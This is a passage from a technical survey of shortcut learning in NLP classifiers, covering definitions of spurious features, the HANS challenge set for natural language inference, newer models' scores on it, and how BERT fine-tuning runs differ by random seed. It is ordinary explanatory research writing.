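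### What makes a feature spurious

Wang and colleagues found two common definitions of a spurious feature. The first is a feature that correlates with the correct label but does not causally affect it. The second is a shortcut, meaning a rule that usually works but does not hold in general.

The two definitions don't always classify a feature the same way. In a collection of film reviews, a famous director's name may predict a favourable review without making it favourable, so the name is spurious by both definitions. In NLI, "not" predicts a contradiction, but it also helps to create one. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts "The differential will not grow", and deleting "not" removes the contradiction. So "not" affects the label, and only the rule "if the hypothesis contains 'not', answer 'contradiction'" is spurious.

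**Competency problems.** Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a much stricter standard. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature gives any information about the label. With K labels, this means that

$$p(y\mid x_i) = \frac{1}{K}$$

for every feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a particular word. They argue that language understanding is like this because the meaning of a text comes from how its words combine. "Amazing" predicts a favourable film review, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. By this standard every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one for "amazing".

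They also model how such correlations arise. Suppose a worker draws examples from an unbiased source with two equally likely labels. Whenever an example combines feature xᵢ with label 0, the worker discards it with probability rᵢ and draws again. All the examples with the feature and label 1 survive, but only a fraction 1 − rᵢ of those with label 0 do, so

$$p(y=1\mid x_i) = \frac{1}{1+(1-r_i)} = \frac{1}{2-r_i}.$$

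This is 1/2 without bias and 2/3 if the worker discards half of the mismatched examples. Collecting more data the same way does not bring it back to 1/2.

The model leads to a statistical test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of its occurrences come with a given label, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for SNLI's three labels. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words at once and corrected for this, so a word needs a z of about 5 to count as an artefact. A word with 1,000 occurrences, 40% of them in contradictions, has a z of 4.5 and falls just short. With 2,000 occurrences and the same share, z is 6.3. A larger dataset built with the same bias will therefore have more detectable artefacts.

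The test flags many inconspicuous words in SNLI, such as "for" and "to" in neutral hypotheses and "there" and "near" in entailed ones. To find out whether models learn such correlations, Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on SNLI and then gave it single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They warn that a one-word input is very unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

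Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this standard groups together different kinds of correlation. For example, a restaurant review might consist of a subject, a verb that may be negated and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" is *informative* because it predicts a favourable review. But the review's label is *invariant* to the word, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given review leaves it just as favourable.

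A word can also affect the correct label without predicting it on its own. Suppose half of the favourable reviews contain "is delicious" and the other half "isn't disappointing", while half of the unfavourable ones contain "is disappointing" and the other half "isn't delicious". Neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, so both meet the standard for a competency problem, but replacing "isn't" with "is", or "delicious" with "disappointing", reverses the label.

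In this example the standard holds only when negation is perfectly balanced and the subject is uncorrelated with the verdict. A larger grammar would add more such conditions, so real datasets would almost never meet them all. Eisenstein recommends removing correlations where a feature predicts the label but changing the feature wouldn't change the label. Finding them requires knowledge of the task, since the frequencies in a dataset can't show whether the label would change if a word were different.

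**Counterfactual invariance.** Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn invariance into a requirement on the model. Let Z be a property that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

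for all values z and z'. For example, if Z is a film's genre, replacing Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, with Hugh Grant, a romance actor, should not change the rating that a model predicts from a review.

The association between a spurious feature and the label often depends on how researchers collected the data, so it can change under distribution shift. For example, a dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many, "horror" will predict a high rating in this dataset but not elsewhere. Veitch and colleagues tested a shift of this kind with BERT, which they trained to predict whether readers found a product review helpful. They set the threshold for "helpful" so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones met it in the training data. On test data where the figures were 80% and 20%, the model's accuracy was worse than chance.

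Under this definition, the researcher chooses Z. A director's name is a reasonable choice for film reviews. Strict invariance to "not" would be a mistake in NLI, because the model would have to give the same answer for "will grow" and "will not grow". When Veitch and colleagues applied their method to negation in MultiNLI, they required only that, among items with the same correct label, the model's predictions have the same distribution with and without negation words. A model that interprets "not" correctly can meet this condition.

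Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish how necessary a feature is for a label from how sufficient it is. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that replacing the feature in an example with both the feature and the label would change the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the probability that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change its label to this one.

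Joshi et al. (2022) define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. Nearly every word is spurious to some degree by this measure, because context can override it, and they concede that the definition may be too strict. The more useful distinction is between spurious features with a low probability of necessity, which are irrelevant to the label, and those with a high probability of necessity, which a correct rule must take into account.

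To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples, then relabelled the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. These values are rough because the sample is so small. They are also averages over contexts, and a feature that is usually irrelevant can matter in a particular sentence, as the film title does in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

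| Definition | Director's name in a film review | "Not" in NLI |
|---|---|---|
| No single feature should predict the label (Gardner and colleagues) | Spurious if it predicts the label | Spurious if it predicts the label |
| The feature is informative, but the label is invariant to it (Eisenstein) | Spurious | Not spurious |
| The prediction should not depend on Z (Veitch and colleagues) | A reasonable requirement | Too strong, since the correct answer can change |
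| Necessity and sufficiency (Joshi and colleagues) | Irrelevant | Necessary but not sufficient |

The two kinds of feature need different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant to the label, from sensitivity tests, which make a minimal change that reverses the correct label. Swapping directors' names is an invariance test, so any change in the prediction is an error. Deleting "not" often changes the correct label, so a changed prediction can't show that the model relies on the word too much.

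As Joshi and colleagues point out, researchers instead have to keep "not" in place and change the rest of the text until the correct label changes. But this introduces other words and constructions that the model may not handle. A wrong answer could mean that the model learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, or that it never learned how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negation. The second problem can occur even when "not" has no correlation with the label in the training data.

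### Which feature a model learns to use

When an intended feature and a spurious one both predict the training labels, the labels alone don't determine which one a model will use. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pretrained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) found that two things predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model. One is its *extractability*, or how easily a classifier can read the feature from the pretrained model's internal representations. The other is the evidence in the fine-tuning data, meaning the examples that separate the two features.

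Joshi and colleagues used an artificial task modelled on an earlier one. Each input is a sequence of ten symbols, and the label is 1 if the first two are identical. The spurious feature is the presence of the symbol 2, and the researchers can vary how strongly it correlates with the label. If every training sequence with matching first symbols contained a 2 and no other sequence did, either feature would predict the label perfectly. Only sequences with one feature and not the other provide evidence against the shortcut. A model should need more of these sequences if the spurious feature is much easier to extract than the intended one.

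Extractability also changes during fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues measured it with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a feature from a model's internal activations, and scored how compactly the probe could encode the feature. In a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, "!!" scored 47.6 when they added it to MultiNLI hypotheses so that it predicted the label "neutral". The score fell to 10.2 when they balanced the data so that "!!" no longer predicted the label. Word overlap, which a correct rule needs, scored 3.5 before balancing and 3.6 after. To predict what a model will learn, researchers therefore have to measure extractability before fine-tuning.

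Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied how pretraining affects whether a model adopts a linguistic or a surface rule. They fine-tuned RoBERTa models to classify sentences, using training data that fit a simple linguistic rule and a simple surface rule equally well. For example, every sentence with label 1 might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the", while every sentence with label 0 has neither. The model's label for a sentence with only one of these properties then shows which rule it adopted. In other experiments, the training data contained some evidence for the linguistic rule over the surface rule.

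Before comparing preferences, they checked that each model represented both the linguistic and the surface feature, since a model can't use a feature it doesn't represent. They found that models learn to represent linguistic features fairly early in pretraining, but need far more data to prefer those features to surface ones. A model that follows a surface rule may therefore already represent the linguistic feature it should have used.

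*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that the preference for easily extracted features seen in ordinary fine-tuning also appears in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn higher rewards.

A prompt is ambiguous in the same way when its worked examples fit more than one rule. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 on such prompts and found that it favoured sentiment over topic. Neither is a shortcut, because a user could have meant either one. Tang and colleagues (2023) found that language models also tend to use spurious correlations among the examples in a prompt. The models tested are now several generations old, so these results are only weak evidence about current ones.

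### Testing whether a model uses a shortcut

Most of these experiments start from a feature that the researchers chose. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the choice and then test whether a particular classifier uses the feature. Their system works in several steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of Python code that checks whether a text has the pattern.
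2. The system repairs faulty code, merges duplicates and keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. For MultiNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to 10.
3. It checks whether the classifier gives the associated label more often when the pattern is present but a different label is correct.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The Python code checks the removal, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
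5. The system counts the classifier as using the pattern if the edits significantly lower its probability for the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

The ten MultiNLI patterns included three versions of word overlap, negation words in the hypothesis, and hypotheses much longer than their premises. BERT used nine of the patterns in all three training runs, and RoBERTa used six. The three that only BERT used were all cues for contradiction. Both models had the same fine-tuning data, so the difference must have another cause. RoBERTa's larger pretraining corpus is a plausible one, given what Warstadt and colleagues found.

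Neither model met the criteria for the pattern that pairs "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. This pattern was the strongest predictor of the ten, multiplying the odds of a contradiction by about 10, compared with 2.86 for negation words in general. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. But the reported average drop was 7.4 points, well above the minimum, so the pattern probably failed on statistical significance. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect an effect.

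It is also hard to remove a feature like "not" without changing anything else. To keep the label "contradiction", the edit has to create the contradiction in another way, and the classifier may react to the new wording. Some edits also change the correct label by mistake, as 6 of 100 accepted edits did in an audit. If all six turned a contradiction into something else, they could lower the average probability of "contradiction" by up to 6 points, most of the 7.9-point drop for negation words. The drops of 11 to 15 points for word overlap are too large for such mistakes alone to explain.

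A comparison with sentiment analysis gives the method some support. Lists of words such as "excellent" and "stupid" predict the label of a film review about as strongly as the NLI cues predict NLI labels, but BERT used none of the 13 lists that Ravuru and Srivastava could test. Their edits didn't change whether a review was favourable, so BERT didn't depend on those particular words. Ravuru and Srivastava explain the result differently. They say that sentiment words are what the task measures, while overlap and negation are logically independent of the correct answer in NLI. Their claim about negation is hard to reconcile with Joshi and colleagues' estimate that replacing a negation word changes the label about 80% of the time.

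On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, both classifiers used all ten patterns. In one training run, BERT's probability for "toxic" fell by 48.5 points when the system removed racial or ethnic terms, although the edits were meant to leave each comment's toxicity unchanged. The largest drop, 66.8 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". But insults often make a comment toxic, so a classifier should use them. The causal test can show that a classifier uses a feature, but deciding whether it should requires knowledge of the task.

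Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for patterns in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training. In its safety section, apologetic refusals perfectly predicted which answer the benchmark marks as better or worse. In another section, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved length, formatting or other properties besides word choice. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model, so these patterns are only candidate shortcuts. Their search can't find shortcuts that depend on topic or style, because a line of code can't check for them.

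## From a pattern of errors to a learned rule

Edits like those of Ravuru and Srivastava can show that a classifier reacts to a feature, but not what rule it follows on new items. To test for a particular rule, researchers write a *challenge set*, a collection of items on which that rule and the intended one give different answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a widely used challenge set for NLI.

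### The HANS challenge set

HANS targets three heuristics, each of which gives the answer "entailment" under a simple condition:

- **Lexical overlap:** every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
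- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete unit in the premise's parse tree, such as a clause. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

Each heuristic is a special case of the one before it. All three work well on MultiNLI. Among the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time. The counts are 1,274 to 72 for the subsequence heuristic and 1,004 to 58 for the constituent heuristic, so each is right about 95% of the time.

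Even the 261 exceptions may do little to stop a model from learning the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by keeping the heuristic and adding a second shortcut for negation.

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each template, 30,000 in all, and made sure that no item written for one heuristic also fell under a narrower one.

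HANS also controls for two other reasons a model might get an item right or wrong. A model could reject "The book read the student" because it is absurd, without comparing it to the premise, so HANS uses nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order. The premise "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model might misread the premise if its training data contained "believe" only with a noun as its object. HANS therefore uses only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in each of the constructions an item requires.

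McCoy and colleagues trained BERT, DA, ESIM and SPINN on MultiNLI. DA compares the words of the two sentences but ignores word order, ESIM reads the words of each sentence in sequence, and SPINN builds its representation along a parse tree. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with the HANS scores in the order lexical overlap, subsequence, constituent.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment correct | HANS, non-entailment correct |
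|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. Half of the HANS items are entailments, so a program that always gave this answer would score 50% overall. A single HANS score is therefore hard to interpret without separate scores for entailment and non-entailment items.

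### The inference and its premises

*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) draws the usual conclusion from such scores, that a model that does poorly on HANS is probably using the heuristics. Spelled out, this argument has three premises.

1. A model that follows the heuristic gives a specific pattern of answers. On HANS this is "entailment" every time, which, as *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) puts it in numbers, means 100% accuracy on one half and 0% on the other.
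2. A model that follows the intended rule gives a different pattern, with high accuracy on both halves.
3. No rival explanation predicts the observed pattern equally well.

If all three premises hold, and the heuristic was not very unlikely to begin with, the model probably follows it. The first two are true because of how HANS was built. The third is much harder to establish because it is a claim about every other explanation anyone might propose.

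A small calculation shows how much depends on the rivals. Suppose a model answers "entailment" on 9 of 10 non-entailment items. If it follows the heuristic 95% of the time, the probability of this result is

$$10 \times 0.95^{9} \times 0.05 \approx 0.315.$$

If it answers by flipping a coin, the probability is

$$10 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.0098.$$

The ratio is about 32, so the result multiplies the prior odds of the heuristic against coin-flipping by 32. A model that followed the intended rule but made errors 5% of the time would produce this result about twice in 100 billion tries, which rules out that explanation.

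But two heuristics that both predict "entailment" on these items give the result the same probability, so the ten answers are no reason to prefer either. For example, both the lexical overlap and the subsequence heuristic predict the wrong answer for "The doctor near the actor danced". Pairs like "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators" can separate them, because the two sentences have the same words in a different order. BERT answered "entailment" on almost all of these pairs, which counts in favour of lexical overlap.

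The calculation also assumes that the ten answers are independent. Each HANS template generates 1,000 items that differ only in their words, so a model that mishandles the construction will tend to get all of them wrong. In the extreme case, ten such items amount to one observation, and the ratio falls from 32 to 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The strength of the evidence from HANS therefore depends more on its 15 non-entailment templates than on the 15,000 items generated from them.

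### Uneven results across constructions

BERT's average scores hide large differences between templates. Each row of the table below pairs a construction in which "entailment" is correct with a similar one in which it is wrong. The columns give the percentage of items on which BERT answered "entailment".

| Construction | When correct | When wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 100 | 100 |
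| Two nouns joined by "and" | 77 | 61 |
| Clause directly after "because" (correct) or "if" and "unless" (wrong) | 100 | 51 |
| Main clause next to "although" (correct) or "if" and "unless" (wrong) | 100 | 100 |
| Clause after "remembered that" (correct) or "said that" (wrong) | 99 | 78 |
| Sentence after "certainly" (correct) or "probably" (wrong) | 100 | 92 |

A model that followed the lexical overlap heuristic 95% of the time would get about 5% right in every non-entailment template. BERT got 39% right on conjunctions, such as the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. With 1,000 items per template, chance can't explain a difference this large, so the heuristic alone doesn't fully describe what BERT learned.

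The 39% on conjunctions is less impressive than it looks, though. BERT also rejected 23% of the conjunction items that are entailments, so part of its success came from a general tendency not to answer "entailment" when the premise contains "and".

Given conditionals like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly labelled "The doctor resigned" as not entailed 49% of the time, but never did so for "The lawyer danced". Someone who understood "if" would reject both inferences. Perhaps BERT learned that "if" makes the next few words doubtful, without learning that a conditional leaves both of its clauses open. This is only a guess made to fit the scores, but it could be tested on sentences like "The lawyer danced if the doctor resigned", which reverse the order of the clauses.

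BERT did worse on subsequences than on constituents, which are a special case of subsequences. McCoy and colleagues raise a similar possibility to explain this result, that a model may adopt a broad heuristic and make exceptions to it. Alternatively, the subsequence items may be harder. The first explanation can fit any set of scores unless someone lists the exceptions beforehand.

Another reason to doubt that lexical overlap is the whole rule is that only 2,419 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs (0.6%) have complete overlap. A rule that applied only to those pairs could contribute almost nothing to BERT's 84% on the test set. BERT may have learned a graded version, in which more shared words make "entailment" more likely. HANS can't distinguish the graded version from the strict one because the overlap is complete in every item. The scores support only the claim that complete overlap strongly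 biases BERT towards "entailment" and that certain words and constructions weaken this bias.

DA is a simpler case because its architecture gives it no information about word order. It must therefore treat "The lawyer called the judge" and "The judge called the lawyer" alike, so there is no need to weigh likelihoods.

### Rival explanations

A model that always answered "entailment" would produce the HANS pattern without using overlap at all. BERT doesn't do this, since giving the same answer every time gets only about a third of MultiNLI items right, and BERT scores well above that. But it might still default to "entailment" on short, artificial sentences, whatever their overlap. A good control would be pairs of similar sentences that differ in one word, such as "The doctor paid the actor" and "The lawyer paid the actor". The HANS results for the four models include no such items. Ravuru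 and Srivastava edited ordinary MultiNLI items and found that BERT does react to overlap, which is some indirect evidence that overlap explains the HANS pattern.

With prompted models, a preference for one answer is a serious possibility. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models on HANS items and a balanced sample of ordinary MultiNLI items. With three worked examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% on the entailment items and 0% on the others for all three heuristics, exactly as the heuristics predict. But it scored only 35.6% on the ordinary items, where answering "entailment" every time would score 33.3%, so it probably gave the same answer to nearly everything. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had almost the same HANS pattern but scored 57.8% on ordinary items, which a constant answer can't explain.

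A preference for one answer can also make a model look worse than it is. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that the model strongly favoured one of the two answers when its prompt contained no examples. With two examples it scored 70.2% on HANS. Choosing both examples from the same class raised this to 73%, and using more examples and shifting the decision threshold raised it to 78.6%. Shifting a threshold can't teach a model syntax, so some of the earlier errors came from the preference. The paper still concludes that such models also rely on overlap by default.

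HANS has two labels instead of MultiNLI's three, because it was often unclear whether an item was a contradiction or neutral. McCoy and colleagues therefore counted a model's answer of "contradiction" or "neutral" as "non-entailment". This could misrepresent a model that gives "entailment" a probability of 40% and the other two labels 30% each. Its top label is "entailment", although it gives non-entailment a total probability of 60%.

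They checked this in two ways. Adding the two probabilities made little difference, because the models almost always gave a single label more than half the probability. They also retrained the models with the two labels merged from the start, and BERT scored 4%, 2% and 20% on the non-entailment items, about as low as before. Label mapping therefore explains very little of the result.

Some HANS premises are unnatural or hard for people to read. Nobody writes "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" in ordinary prose, and in "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", a reader first takes the doctors to be the people presented. To measure the difficulty, McCoy and colleagues collected answers from crowd workers and from three linguists unfamiliar with the project. The crowd workers got 76% right and the linguists 97%. The 76% may overstate the average worker's accuracy, because it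 covers only the 95 participants who got all ten easy control questions right and excludes the 105 who missed at least one.

The crowd workers made errors about equally often on both labels, scoring 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments. This suggests that difficulty alone produces errors in both directions, whereas the models' errors were almost all in one direction.

This comparison assumes that models guess when sentences are difficult, as people do. A model might instead have a default answer for unfamiliar sentences. A second dataset, made up of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", provides a little more evidence. As in HANS, the premise and hypothesis contain the same words, but the vocabulary and grammar are different. BERT scored 100% on the entailments, 28% on the short non-entailments and 26% on the long ones. So the imbalance is not limited to the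 HANS templates, although these sentences are also artificial and often implausible.

After ordinary fine-tuning, Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT models scored 9.5% on the non-entailment items for lexical overlap. The score rose to 54.3% with a training method that discourages a model from relying on a given list of surface patterns. Their own system had found the patterns on the list, which included word overlap.

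That may be weaker evidence that overlap caused the errors than it looks. A list of single-word cues, which cannot express overlap between two sentences, raised the score to 40.1%, so much of the improvement may be a general effect of the training method, such as fewer "entailment" answers overall. However, the single-word result comes from one training run, and HANS scores vary a lot between runs of the same model.

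Together these checks support the 2019 conclusion fairly well for BERT. Label mapping and a constant answer fail as explanations, and difficulty explains the imbalance poorly. BERT may still be defaulting to "entailment" on odd sentences. Even a well-supported rule would describe only BERT's answers, and finding the computation that produces them requires examining the model's internals.

### Newer models on HANS

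There appear to be no published HANS scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The most recent results are for small models or models from 2024 and earlier. The table compares some of these results with BERT's. The figures for BERT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 are averages over the three heuristics.

| Model | Method | Entailment correct (%) | Non-entailment correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuned on MultiNLI | 97 | 12 |
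| Llama 2 13B Chat | Prompted, no examples | 98 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted, no examples | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on part of MultiNLI | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned on part of MultiNLI | 99.2 | 45.1 |

The last two rows come from *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Both models scored 92% to 93% on MultiNLI, well above BERT, but got most of the non-entailment items wrong. Scores of around 40% could mean that a model relies on overlap everywhere but less strongly than BERT, or that it handles some constructions well and fails completely on others. Distinguishing these explanations would require scores for each template.

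In the 2024 tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4's errors on non-entailment items were concentrated in two categories. It got 100% of the lexical overlap items right, but 80% of the constituent items and 73.5% of the subsequence items. GPT-4 clearly does not follow the lexical overlap heuristic. Its subsequence score is close to the 77% that crowd workers scored across all non-entailment items. But it got 95.8% of the subsequence items right when the correct answer was "entailment", so its errors, unlike people's, still lean towards that answer.

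Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning raised its score on the constituent items to 94% but lowered its score on the subsequence items to 61.3%. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which Gemini-Pro wrongly infers "The professor recommended the bankers" from "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers". Its written analysis describes the hypothesis as a restatement of the premise. We would expect this from a model using the subsequence heuristic, if the written analysis reflects how the model reached its answer.

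Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI without examples. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, released in 2025, scored 52.3% on HANS with a few examples in its prompt. This model is tiny by current standards, and an overall score so close to 50% could come from guessing as easily as from a heuristic.

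*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025), a newer paper with a similar aim, tests whether larger models can tell who did what in sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Half of the sentences describe plausible events, and the rest have the same structure but describe implausible ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. A model that used only the structure should do equally well on both.

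Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered about 80% of the questions about sentences with one nested clause and between 24% and 52% of those about sentences with six. Accuracy was similar for plausible and implausible sentences with fewer than three nested clauses. From three on, it was higher for plausible sentences, and the difference averaged more than 9 percentage points at six. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models shift from relying on structure to relying on plausibility as sentences become more complex.

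The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence from HANS. The implausible sentences use odder verbs, such as "trumpeted at" and "echolocated", and several in a row may be harder to parse whatever they mean. A drop in accuracy is also a less specific prediction than a particular wrong answer. If models rely on plausibility, their wrong answers should describe the more plausible event, and counting such answers would test the claim more directly. Madhusudan and colleagues did find cases of this in the written reasoning of models with extended reasoning switched on, and these models were more accurate overall.

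### Why passing is not proof

Passing a challenge set shows that a model does not follow the heuristic the set was built to detect, but the model may still follow another wrong rule that gives the right answers on that set.

One such rule is to answer "non-entailment" too often. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Mistral-7B, with no examples in its prompt, got 96.2% of the non-entailment items for lexical overlap right, nearly as many as GPT-4. But it got only 53.9% of the entailment items right, a weakness that a challenge set without entailments would not have revealed.

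Min and colleagues saw a HANS score rise for this kind of reason when they gave GPT-4o a diagram of each sentence's meaning, written as text, along with the sentence itself. The model's HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. They found that the diagrams exaggerated superficial differences between the sentences, which led the model to answer "non-entailment" more often. This helps on HANS, where models usually err by answering "entailment".

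A model can also learn a narrow rule for each construction in the test. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with HANS-like examples that included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, it scored 0% on entailed passives. It had probably learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment". This rule and the intended rule give the same answer on non-entailed passives, so the likelihood ratio between them is again 1, however many such items the test contains.

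Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Megatron-Turing's accuracy on HANS rose with the number of examples when they could come from the same construction as the test item, but not when they had to come from other constructions. A high score may therefore reflect a match between the examples and the test.

Training data could provide such matches too, because HANS and the code that generates it have been public since 2019. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) searched the pretraining data of two models they had trained for eight-token sequences from HANS and found almost none. This search would miss the same constructions with different nouns and verbs.

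## Equal test scores, different rules

A training program sets some of a model's starting parameters at random and shuffles the training examples, and both depend on a number called the random *seed*. Two fine-tuned BERT models can reach the same test score but learn very different things, even when their training runs differ only in their seeds.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. Underspecification becomes a problem when the equally good models behave differently on other data, because nothing in the procedure favours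 the ones that behave well.

In MultiNLI, for example, fewer than 0.1% of training pairs contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. If the same is true of the held-out set, a model could apply the heuristic to every fully overlapping pair and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of held-out accuracy.

Underspecification differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on held-out examples than on its training examples, so a held-out test detects overfitting. The models that an underspecified procedure returns all pass that test. Underspecification also differs from ordinary noise in the scores. A test with 1,000 items measures accuracy with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Adding items reduces that error, but it would not reduce a difference between two models that follow different rules.

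D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from cases where the best score on the training distribution requires a spurious feature. For example, one classifier for skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that isn't in the image, so a classifier that ignored the marks could score lower on similar data. We would therefore expect every run to learn to use the marks. If the procedure is underspecified, runs will differ in how much they use the spurious feature, and a better rule need not lower held-out accuracy. Large variation between runs on OOD data is therefore a sign of underspecification.

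### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained parameters and used the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting parameters of the small classifier on top of BERT.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MultiNLI items. Pairs of models gave the same answer on 93.1% of items on average, and 6,526 of the 9,815 items were answered correctly by all 100 models.

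On HANS, the challenge set for overlap heuristics, the models still labeled almost all the entailment items correctly. But their accuracy on the non-entailment items ranged from 5% to 55% for lexical overlap, from 1% to 14% for subsequences and from 3% to 24% for constituents. The table gives the range for some of the constructions, in percent.

| Non-entailment construction | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
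|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so "The doctors saw the manager") | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Subsequence after a preposition ("The managers near the scientist shouted", so "The scientist shouted") | 0 | 12 | 35 |
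| Clause directly after "if" or "unless" | 14 | 41 | 70 |
| Main clause next to "if" or "unless" | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the original HANS result, BERT scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects, the bottom of this range. The run that scored 66% would have given much weaker evidence that BERT relied on lexical overlap and not only on subsequences.

Other findings held in every run. No model got more than 4% of the passives right. Every model also did better on the clause directly after "if" or "unless" than on the main clause, the same odd pattern seen in the original BERT.

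Word order might explain why passives are so consistently hard. The hypothesis "The senators helped the managers" keeps the word order of its premise, "The senators were helped by the managers". In the paper's examples of the other four lexical overlap constructions, the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words. Perhaps the runs differ mainly in how much reordering weakens their bias towards "entailment". This is only a guess from the averages, but it would also explain why subsequence items, which keep the order, get low scores in nearly every run.

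None of the 100 models learned the intended rule. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, so even 66% is a poor result for telling a subject from an object. The models are better described as having the same kind of bias to very different degrees.

### Different pretraining seeds

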